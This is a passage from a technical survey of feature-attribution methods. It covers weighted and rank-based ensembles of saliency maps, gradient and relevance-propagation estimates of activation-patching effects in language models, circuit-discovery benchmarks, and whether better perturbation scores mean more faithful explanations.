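Taking the plain mean of the maps did worse than the best single method on every network. Combining them with optimised weights did better than the best single method on all five, by 11% on ResNet-18 and 13% on DeiT. Faithfulness correlation also rose, from 0.459 for the best single method to 0.481 on ResNet-18 and from 0.311 to 0.372 on DeiT. Results on four other image collections, three of them medical, were in the same direction.

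The comparison gives the optimised weights one advantage, because they change from image to image while the best single method is the same for all 500. A stricter comparison would use the same 50 perturbations to pick one map for each image. Some of the improvement may come from this kind of selection, since the optimisation can also discard a bad map by giving it no weight.

For most methods, the fitted weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across images, and the methods with the most weight differed between networks. An engineer therefore can't fit the weights once and reuse them, as they could with tuned LRP rules.

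Some of the variation makes sense. In another experiment, Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they favoured sparse maps. The sparse versions received significantly more weight when the object covered less than 20% of the picture than when it covered over 60%, and nobody had to set the sparsity in advance.

#### Mixing gradients and perturbations

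In a small experiment with 100 images and a ResNet-18, Decker and colleagues directly tested whether maps from both families complement each other. They combined three gradient-based methods (DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and gradient × input), separately combined three perturbation methods (LIME, Shapley values and occlusion), and then combined all six.

| Maps combined | Infidelity | Average sensitivity |
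|---|---|---|
| Three gradient-based | 2.82 | 0.65 |
| Three perturbation | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| All six | 2.76 | 0.46 |

They fitted separate weights for each column. The gradient-based set was more faithful and the perturbation set more stable, but combining all six maps did better than either set on both measures. The margins are small, and six maps give the optimisation more freedom than three. In a separate test with only gradient methods, infidelity was 2.69 with two maps, 2.46 with three and 2.43 with seven. Having more maps could therefore explain part of the 0.06 improvement over the gradient-based set. That set was also already a hybrid, because its weights were chosen using perturbations.

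#### Transfer to other tests

Weights fitted to blurred regions should also work when the removed pixels are replaced with black or the image's mean colour. Decker and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18 with seven gradient methods. They also used ROAD (Remove and Debias), which replaces the highest-scored pixels with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours and records the change in confidence. Lower is better in every column of this table, including ROAD, where scores can be negative. The best single method differs between columns.

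| Weights | Infidelity, zero | Infidelity, mean colour | ROAD, 10% removed | ROAD, average of 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 3.14 | 3.10 | −3.09 | −9.84 |
| Plain mean | 3.16 | 3.23 | −2.21 | −9.57 |
| Fitted to infidelity | 2.82 | 2.78 | −2.66 | −9.50 |
| Fitted to stability | 2.97 | 2.93 | −3.36 | −10.37 |
| Fitted to both | 2.83 | 2.80 | −3.30 | −10.25 |

The gain in infidelity carried over to both new baselines but not to ROAD, where the weights fitted to infidelity did worse than the best single method and, on average, worse than the plain mean. The weights fitted to stability did best on ROAD, although fitting them involved no removals. Decker and colleagues correctly write that in every test one of their strategies did best, but a user has to choose the strategy beforehand. Their default, optimising both measures together, is the sensible choice on these figures.

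The gain in faithfulness correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. *DeepFaith* (2025) notes that infidelity, faithfulness correlation and two related measures all compare summed attribution scores with the effects of perturbation, and proves that a single ideal attribution, if one exists, would be optimal under all four. Improving one measure is therefore likely to improve another somewhat.

#### Computing time

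Fitting weights to infidelity took 0.75 seconds per image on a ResNet-18, and fitting them to stability took 7.5 seconds. Infidelity needs one forward pass per perturbation, but stability requires recomputing all seven maps for each altered image, or 350 new maps for 50 perturbations. On DenseNet-121, optimising both took 38.5 seconds. Decker and colleagues consider this minor for critical decisions, but it is much slower than the single backward pass that makes LRP attractive.

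### What optimised weights cannot repair

The guarantee covers only the chosen measure. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that mixing can't correct an error that all the maps share, so they recommend a diverse set of methods.

LRP-0 and occlusion both give $x_2$ a score of 1 and $x_3$ a score of −2, so mixing them can change only the score of $x_1$. The table compares the squared errors over all seven removals.

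| Attribution | Scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 1, −2) | 3 |
| Best mixture of LRP-0 and occlusion | (1.25, 1, −2) | 2.75 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (1.43, 0.71, −1.14) | 2.71 |
| Mean of LRP-γ and occlusion | (1.21, 0.86, −1.57) | 1.86 |
| Best possible scores | (1.125, 0.625, −1.375) | 1.63 |

The choice of maps matters more here than the choice of weights. The propagation rule LRP-γ alone does slightly better than the best mixture of LRP-0 and occlusion. The unweighted mean of LRP-γ and occlusion does much better still and comes close to the best that any three scores can achieve. LRP-γ differs from occlusion on all three features, and its errors partly offset occlusion's.

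The normalisation in the ImageNet experiments takes absolute values, so every map, and therefore every mixture, has only non-negative scores. The neuron's LRP-0 scores become (1, 0.5, 1) and its occlusion scores become (0.5, 0.5, 1). Both sets of scores now imply that removing $x_3$ lowers the output, but removing it raises the output by 2. If some regions of a photograph count against the predicted class, no choice of weights can recover that information.

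Optimising for stability alone has a different weakness. If one candidate assigns the same scores to every input, its average sensitivity is zero, and the quadratic programme can give it all the weight. Real attribution methods are less extreme, but there was a slight sign of this problem in the first ImageNet experiment, where weights fitted to stability had a higher infidelity on ResNet-18 (2.956) than the plain mean (2.928). In the transfer tests, which used the other set of maps, weights fitted to stability improved on the plain mean.

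Including infidelity in the objective protects against a constant map, because such a map predicts perturbation effects badly. Decker and colleagues also suggest a term that rewards maps for changing when the network's weights are randomised. But this term enters with a minus sign, so the objective may no longer be convex, and the two theorems do not cover it.

### Voting on ranks

Recent work has moved from averaging scores to voting on rankings, which removes the problem of scale. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, rank the features by LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that finds simple rules sufficient for a prediction. They rate each ranking for faithfulness, stability and complexity. A decision procedure called TOPSIS condenses the three ratings into one weight. It imagines an ideal ranking with the best value on every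 criterion and an opposite one with the worst, and computes

$$C_i = \frac{S_i^{-}}{S_i^{+} + S_i^{-}} ,$$

where $S_i^{+}$ and $S_i^{-}$ are the distances of method $i$ from the ideal and from its opposite. If method $i$ gives feature $j$ the rank $r_{ij}$, a weighted sum then scores the feature as

$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{r_{ij}^2} ,$$

so a first place counts four times as much as a second.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight ways of setting the weights and three voting rules on five datasets, using random forests as the models. TOPSIS and the weighted sum performed best. They aimed only for a combined ranking that did not come last on any criterion. The weights depend only on how good each method is by itself, and not on whether two methods make the same errors, which is the information in the off-diagonal entries of $M$. Since the method uses no backward pass, it aggregates perturbation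 methods and is not a hybrid.

Xu and colleagues include both families. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, combine ten attribution methods, among them Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, and ask when voting works. The voting rules come with a theory. They recover the true ranking $\pi^{*}$ if the observed rankings $\pi$ are independent and follow the noise model

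$$P(\pi \mid \pi^{*}) \propto \exp\big( -\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^{*}) \big) ,$$

in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely with its distance $d$ from the true one. Here $\gamma$ sets the level of noise and has nothing to do with the LRP rule.

Explanations of one network are never independent. To test how much this matters, Xu and colleagues trained models on separate parts of the data, and found no meaningful difference from training them on the same data. The noise model mattered more. Because the true ranking is unknown, they measured how far each method's ranking was from the combined ranking instead, and checked whether these distances fitted the noise model's formula. They kept only the smallest group of top explanations that passed this check.

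In a test on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, fidelity was measured by masking the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image, with lower scores being better. The best single explanation scored 0.34 and the simple average scored 0.37.

| Voting rule | All explanations | Filtered explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 |

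Voting after the filter always beat the best single method here, but voting with all ten methods never did. On a second measure, which counts changes in the predicted class, the best single explanation scored 0.34 and the filtered votes scored 0.37 to 0.43, where lower is better. On images of skin lesions, the filtered votes did better on both measures. It is hard to tell how much the noise model itself contributes, because keeping only the top explanations also removes the weak ones, and Mahlau and Nolde's experiment suggests that this helps even without any theory.

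### Across models and within regions

Some methods average over models as well. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) explains a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network separately, using DeepLIFT for the network. It then scales the three attributions to the same length and takes their mean. A feature that raises one model's output and lowers another's ends up near zero. The mean is useful for learning which features matter in the data regardless of the model, but it is a poor explanation of the network's own prediction because two thirds of the evidence comes from the other models.

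Other approaches try to reduce disagreement between attribution methods instead of averaging their maps. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* mentions PEAR, which makes consensus between explainers a training goal. GRANITE leaves the model unchanged and divides the input space into regions where interactions or correlations have little influence, so that the methods agree within each region.

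The neuron has such a region, where no input is negative and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least as large as $x_3$. Removing any single feature there never takes the sum below zero, so the kink has no effect and LRP-0 and occlusion give identical scores. At the input (2, 1, 0.5), for example, both give (2, 1, −0.5). The input (2, 1, 2) lies outside the region because $x_2$ is smaller than $x_3$, and the two maps still give $x_1$ different scores.

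## Relevance propagation as an estimate of patching effects in language models

Attribution to components inside a language model has a more definite target than a combined attribution map, which has no known correct map to match. The target is the patching effect, the change caused by replacing one component's activation with its value from another prompt. Researchers can measure this effect exactly, but only for one replacement at a time, so they usually estimate it with a backward pass. Since 2025, some estimates have used LRP rules instead of plain gradients.

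### Activation patching

Language models predict the next token of a text. The model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons, process each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are all components, and the small set of components responsible for one behaviour is called a circuit.

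Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The output to explain is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs it again on one of them with a single activation copied from the other. If $\mathcal{L}(a)$ is the output as a function of that activation, $a$ its original value and $a'$ its value on the other prompt, the patching effect is

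$$c = \mathcal{L}(a') - \mathcal{L}(a) .$$

This is occlusion applied to a component, with the opposite sign and with $a'$ as the baseline. $a'$ is a less arbitrary baseline than a grey square because the model itself produces it on ordinary text. Both prompts contain the same two names, so patching finds the components that track which name appears twice, not those that recognise names.

The three-input neuron can represent the last step of such a model, with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ as internal activations. Suppose they are (2, 1, 2) on the original prompt and (0, 0, 2) on the other. Patching either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. Patching $x_3$ changes nothing because its value is the same on both prompts.

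Each patch requires its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Patching each MLP neuron at each token would take about 31 million.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor expansion around the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L}(a') \approx \mathcal{L}(a) + (a' - a)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} , \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{c} = (a' - a)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} .$$

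One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every token in the GPT-2 XL example.

The estimates are also additive, so the estimate for an MLP block is the sum of the estimates for its neurons, whereas measured effects need not add up. For the three-input neuron, attribution patching gives −2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Like LRP-0's score, the estimate for $x_1$ is wrong because the gradient does not account for the neuron switching off halfway.

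Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which the experimenter then confirms by patching the top candidates. False negatives are therefore more harmful than false positives, because the experimenter doesn't patch components with low estimates.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the connections between components, and kept those with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched ones that people had worked out by hand better than those found by ACDC, an automated search that uses real patching. Yet the estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The slope of the fitted line was 0.531, so an estimate was typically about twice the true effect.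 When Syed and colleagues gradually moved several activations whose effects were badly overestimated from one value to the other, the output levelled off on the way, as it does for $x_1$ in the neuron.

The method fails completely if the output measure has zero gradient at the original prompt. This happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is zero without a patch and can't be negative, so it has a minimum at the original prompt.

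#### Normalisation and large activations

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. A main reason is that normalisation layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block uses it, so the effect of one entry depends on all the others.

If a stream has just two entries, (3, 4), and a layer divides them by their root mean square, 3.54, the first normalised entry is 0.85. Patching in (4, −3) from the other prompt leaves the root mean square unchanged and raises the first normalised entry to 1.13, so the true effect is 0.28. The derivatives of that entry at (3, 4) are 0.18 and −0.14, and the stream entries change by 1 and −7, so the estimate is 1.13, four times the true effect. For a small patch, from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9), the estimate is correct to within 1%.

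Attention causes errors in the other direction. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradient of the softmax is tiny. Suppose one of two tokens leads by 5 in attention score and so has a weight of 0.993. A patch that makes it trail by 5 lowers the weight by 0.99, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.07. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a source of false negatives and corrects it by recomputing the softmax exactly whenever a patch changes a query or a key. It uses the gradient approximation only for the rest of the network.

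Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, the error is

$$c - \hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder} .$$

$H$ depends on everything between the component and the output. In three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature made them worse than leaving them uncorrected. Computing the full term takes one extra backward pass. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

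### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula of attribution patching but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. An LRP backward pass gives each activation $a_i$ a relevance $R_i = a_i\,\rho_i$, and the propagation coefficient $\rho_i$ is therefore the relevance per unit of activation. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies this coefficient by the change in activation:

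$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}} = (a' - a)^{\top} \rho .$$

It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

In a linear layer, LRP-0 passes the coefficient back through the weights, exactly as backpropagation passes back the gradient. With that rule, linear layers add nothing to gradient × input. Any difference has to come from the nonlinear operations, each of which has a rule that treats one part of the computation as constant:

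| Operation | Treated as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation (LN-rule) | The number that the layer divides by |
| GELU and SiLU activation functions (identity rule) | The factor that multiplies the input |
| Attention (AH-rule) | The attention weights |
| Multiplicative gate (half-rule) | Half of the product |

The LN-rule treats normalisation as multiplication by a fixed number. In the two-entry example, replacing (3, 4) with (4, −3) leaves the divisor unchanged, so the rule exactly predicts the 0.28 increase in the first normalised entry. The rule is less accurate when the patch changes the size of the residual stream. Replacing (3, 4) with (3, 0) shrinks the divisor, which raises the first normalised entry by 0.57. The gradient predicts 0.54 and the LN-rule predicts 0. The LN-rule therefore suits patches that change the content of the residual stream but not its overall size.

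**Activation functions** in language models are often smooth relatives of the ReLU. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a sigmoid factor between 0 and 1. With this factor held constant, the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the derivative. For a ReLU the two are the same, so on the three-input neuron RelP makes the same errors as attribution patching. Replacing the neuron's ReLU with SiLU separates them:

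| Activation set to zero | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −1.00 | −1.86 | −1.46 | −1.25 |
| $x_2$ | −0.73 | −0.93 | −0.73 | −0.78 |
| $x_3$ | 2.13 | 1.86 | 1.46 | 2.46 |

RelP is exact for $x_2$ because patching it brings the sum to zero, which is the change the ratio describes. RelP is more accurate than attribution patching for $x_1$ but less accurate for $x_3$, whose patch moves the sum away from zero. All three RelP scores are 0.79 times the attribution patching scores, so the two sets correlate equally well with the true effects. RelP can improve a correlation only where its rules rescale different components by different amounts.

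The attention rule conserves relevance but passes none of it to the queries and keys. The estimated effect is therefore zero for any patch that acts only through the attention pattern.

Gates multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, like the products for which AttnLRP halves the relevance (the half-rule). If the factors are 2 and 3 and a patch sets both to zero, the product falls by 6. The half-rule gives this value, while the gradient gives 12. The gradient is more accurate for small changes. If both factors rise by 10%, the product rises by 1.26, which the gradient estimates as 1.2 and the half-rule as 0.6.

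In these examples, the LRP rules work best for large replacements, while the gradient works best for small ones. This fits the purpose of RelP, since attribution patching already works well for small patches.

### The indirect-object experiment

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on eight open models, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. They used the LN-rule, the identity rule and LRP-0 in every model, but no attention rule. They also used the half-rule in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which have gates. In each model they patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and computed the Pearson correlation between the estimated and measured effects. AtP stands for attribution patching.

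| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
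| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Its gains on attention outputs are mostly small, partly because attribution patching already does well there.

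For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. GPT-2 has no gates, so this improvement comes entirely from the normalisation and activation rules. A few bad estimates may largely explain the low starting value, since Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers. In both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, attribution patching gave poor estimates for the first MLP block, which in GPT-2 Small works as an extension of the token embeddings and responds very nonlinearly.

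RelP's results are weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, though one model is not enough to tell whether size is the cause. Even on that model's MLP outputs, the correlation is 0.622, so RelP accounts for only 39% of the variance in the true effects.

### Sparse feature circuits

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error term. People can often say what these features represent.

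Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the features with which Pythia-70M matches a verb to its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They selected features on 300 sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 100 others. The test replaces everything outside the circuit $C$ with its mean activation and computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)} ,$$

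where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component at its mean. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

RelP reached about the same faithfulness with a single backward pass as Integrated Gradients did with ten steps. It did somewhat better on neuron circuits, and on feature circuits without the error terms of the attention and MLP autoencoders. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

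That contrast made neurons look like a poor unit for circuits, but later work with RelP suggests otherwise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. Their RelP circuits are as sparse and faithful as those built from autoencoder features, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). The two neuron counts are not directly comparable, since one is for explaining half of a behaviour and the other for controlling it. Still, using neurons avoids the need to train an autoencoder.

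### Matryoshka attribution and the MIB benchmark

A circuit test removes many components together, whereas activation patching replaces one. The three-input neuron shows how much their results can differ. When the other prompt gives (0, 0, 2), patching either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone lowers the output by 1, which makes each activation look indispensable, but patching both also lowers it by 1. If the test instead starts from (0, 0, 2), where the output is 0, each activation looks useless because restoring either one alone leaves the output at 0, yet restoring both brings it back to 1.

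Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores from joint replacements instead. Every component $H$ has a score $s_H$. At each training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and turns the scores into a soft mask:

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k) , \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_H \alpha_H = k .$$

Each component's activation is then a mixture, with weight $\alpha_H$ on the value it computes in the masked model and $1 - \alpha_H$ on its value from the other prompt. A backward pass shows how the output would change with each score, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. Because $k$ changes from step to step, the method learns a single ranking that has to work for circuits of every size. Smaller circuits are contained in larger ones, which is why the method is named after nesting dolls.

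This makes Matryoshka attribution a hybrid that searches for a perturbation, as optimised-mask methods do for images. It is also closely related to the gradient methods. The gradient for each score is an attribution patching estimate computed on the partly patched model, minus a weighted average of these estimates over all components. With plain gradient descent, the expected result of the first step is a weighted form of Integrated Gradients. Later steps differ from Integrated Gradients because they compute the estimates with the current mask in place.

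Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). It has 12 combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B and tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each method, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, gives all others their values from the other prompt and measures faithfulness. Its main score, the CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A random ranking gets about 0.25. A second measure, compactness, counts how often the patched model still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. These are the validation averages for heads and MLP blocks:

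| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights constant | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient in attention | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The third row is closest to the original RelP experiments, which had no attention rule. In that row, RelP clearly beats attribution patching with the same amount of compute, but it does much worse than ten-step Integrated Gradients, which it had matched on the feature circuits of Pythia-70M.

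The choice of attention rules explains much of the gap. AttnLRP also takes a single backward pass, and in this comparison it differs from RelP only in its attention rules. It applies the half-rule to both matrix products in attention and keeps the ordinary gradient of the softmax. This raises the CPR from 0.85 to 1.32. LRP can therefore match ten-step Integrated Gradients on this benchmark, though not with the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose.

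Results for individual tasks vary more than the averages suggest. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, RelP scored 0.25 with constant attention weights, no better than chance, and 1.41 with the ordinary gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.11 with constant attention weights and 0.41 with the ordinary gradient. Both versions scored 0.25 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, although RelP's correlations with patching had exceeded 0.92 in the similar Qwen2-0.5B. The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on MLP blocks, not attention heads. Misjudging a few MLP blocks can ruin a circuit because nearly all the tokens' information passes through these blocks.

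On the test set, Matryoshka attribution outperformed AttnLRP by 0.74 on average, ten-step Integrated Gradients by 0.77 and exact one-at-a-time patching by 0.92. When original activations were instead restored one at a time, exact patching trailed Matryoshka attribution by 1.78, about as far as a random ranking did. A perfect estimate of single patching effects would therefore still have done worse than AttnLRP. The correlations in the indirect-object experiment measure how well RelP approximates activation patching, not how well it finds circuits.

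Matryoshka attribution's large lead in CPR should be discounted somewhat, because the method trains directly on the logit difference that CPR measures, and this difference has no upper limit. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can have a faithfulness far above 1, just as the neuron's output rises from 1 to 3 if a mask removes $x_3$. On compactness, which does not reward faithfulness above 1, the method leads ten-step Integrated Gradients by only 0.01. For edge circuits, its default version has lower compactness than Integrated Gradients (0.83 against 0.93), despite a higher CPR (6.59 against 1.61).

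For single MLP neurons in Llama, AttnLRP averaged a CPR of 1.63 over eight tasks, compared with 1.47 for Integrated Gradients and 6.22 for Matryoshka attribution. So relevance rules still do slightly better than averaged gradients at this finer level, where exact patching takes the most compute.

### Consistency and specificity

We may learn little from even a faithful circuit about how a model performs a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests circuits for two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than other tasks.

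They studied six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components by RelP and, separately, by EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients between the two prompts. The task's circuit consists of the components in at least half of these selections. They repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons.

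| Measure | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples, heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Reuse across examples, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit, taken as the median across examples. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is set to zero instead.

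Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but hardly specific. Different tasks rely on largely the same MLP blocks, and zeroing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task almost as much as the task itself. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they show little consistency. RelP's head and block circuits are slightly more specific than EAP-IG's, but the choice of unit matters far more than the method. Sparse autoencoder features, tested on Gemma-2-2B, gave results similar to those for neurons.

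The indirect object task was an exception. Removing its neuron-level circuit did not change the model's accuracy on the task, even though the circuit was built from neurons with high attribution scores. RelP's main experiment used the same task, so the strong correlations it found may not carry over to neurons.

The two methods also disagreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their component scores on the same example. Two sets of scores with that correlation cannot both have a rank correlation above 0.82 with the true effects, so at least one method was often noticeably inaccurate. For the same task, the overlap between the two methods' circuits, as a share of all the components in either, was 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The circuit found for a task therefore depends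 on the attribution method as well as the model.

### Rules, prompts and joint effects

RelP needs a rule for each kind of operation, and a new architecture may contain an operation that has no rule yet, whereas attribution patching works on any differentiable model without changes. The choice of rules also affects the results, as the attention variants on MIB show. Users can select rules with perturbation tests, as the AttnLRP paper did with a grid search, but this adds a tuning stage to a method used mainly for its speed.

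Both methods also need a second prompt that lines up with the first token by token and has a different single-token answer. Such pairs are easy to write for templates about John and Mary but hard to write for an essay or a long chain of reasoning. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form text and tasks without an obvious counterfactual as open problems.

Interactions between components are harder to add. In the Taylor expansion, patching components $i$ and $j$ together contributes terms of the form $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$, which are missing from any sum of separate estimates. Zhang and Wang note that the number of passes needed to measure all of these interactions grows with the square of the number of components. A model like those in the consistency study has roughly 300,000 MLP neurons, which form about 45 billion pairs.

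Matryoshka attribution avoids computing the pairs by training on joint replacements, and a variant of it uses another version of the model as the counterfactual instead of paired prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues learned which weight differences between a base model and its instruction-tuned version produce a given behaviour, using a reward for whole responses instead of a single-token score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the differences responsible for most refusals of harmful requests made up about 1% of the weights. Restoring that 1% to its base values lowered accuracy on a mathematics test only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.5%.

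## Does a better perturbation score mean a more faithful explanation?

Tuned LRP rules, optimised masks and fitted map weights all come from a search for a better perturbation score. The people who run these searches usually want a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the network arrived at its output, whether or not it looks plausible. The argument that connects the two has three steps:

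1. Perturbation effects show what the model uses.
2. The score measures how well an explanation agrees with those effects.
3. Raising the score therefore makes the explanation more faithful.

The argument works for the linear neuron $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, because one list of scores predicts the effect of every removal, and searching for the best perturbation score finds that list. For deep networks, any of the three steps may fail.

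### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing a feature can produce an input that did not appear in the training data. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_3$ were equal in every training example for the three-input neuron $f$, as they are at (2, 1, 2). They cancel in $f$, so the neuron $h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ would give the same output on every training example. Yet occlusion at (2, 1, 2) gives (1, 1, −2) for $f$ and (0, 1, 0) for $h$. The results differ only because occlusion uses inputs such as (0, 1, 2), where training did not constrain the neuron's behaviour.

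One response is to define removal so that it never leaves the data. Sarpong and Commey call this the conditional value. When only the features in $S$ are present, it averages the output over data points that match $x$ on those features:

$$v^{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \big] .$$

In the example, removing $x_1$ now has no effect, because $x_3 = 2$ implies $x_1 = 2$. But $f$ and $h$ also become indistinguishable, although only one of them subtracts $x_3$. The conditional value can also credit features that a model ignores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work in which conditional SHAP gave large scores to completely irrelevant features.

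The defence of ordinary removal is that it is a real intervention on the model. The experimenter changes only $x_1$, and the output of this neuron falls by 1. That is a fact about $f$ regardless of the training data, and it matters for any input where $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ. But it is not a fact about the world. Setting the income field of a loan application to zero shows how the model treats that field, but not what would happen to an applicant who lost their income, since other fields would change too.

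The defence is weaker for images, because covering pixels also introduces new patterns. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared six attribution methods with random removal in pixel-flipping tests. It concluded that the output falls both because the image loses information and because the isolated altered pixels make it unlike the training images. Only the fall caused by lost information helps show what evidence the network used.

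The colour used to cover image segments also affects the result. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered increasing numbers of segments in eight ways: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own mean colour. The mean colour hid less from the classifier than any fixed colour did. The gap was wider for smaller segments, which are more uniform and so closer to their mean colour. A segment can therefore seem unimportant because the replacement colour changed it very little.

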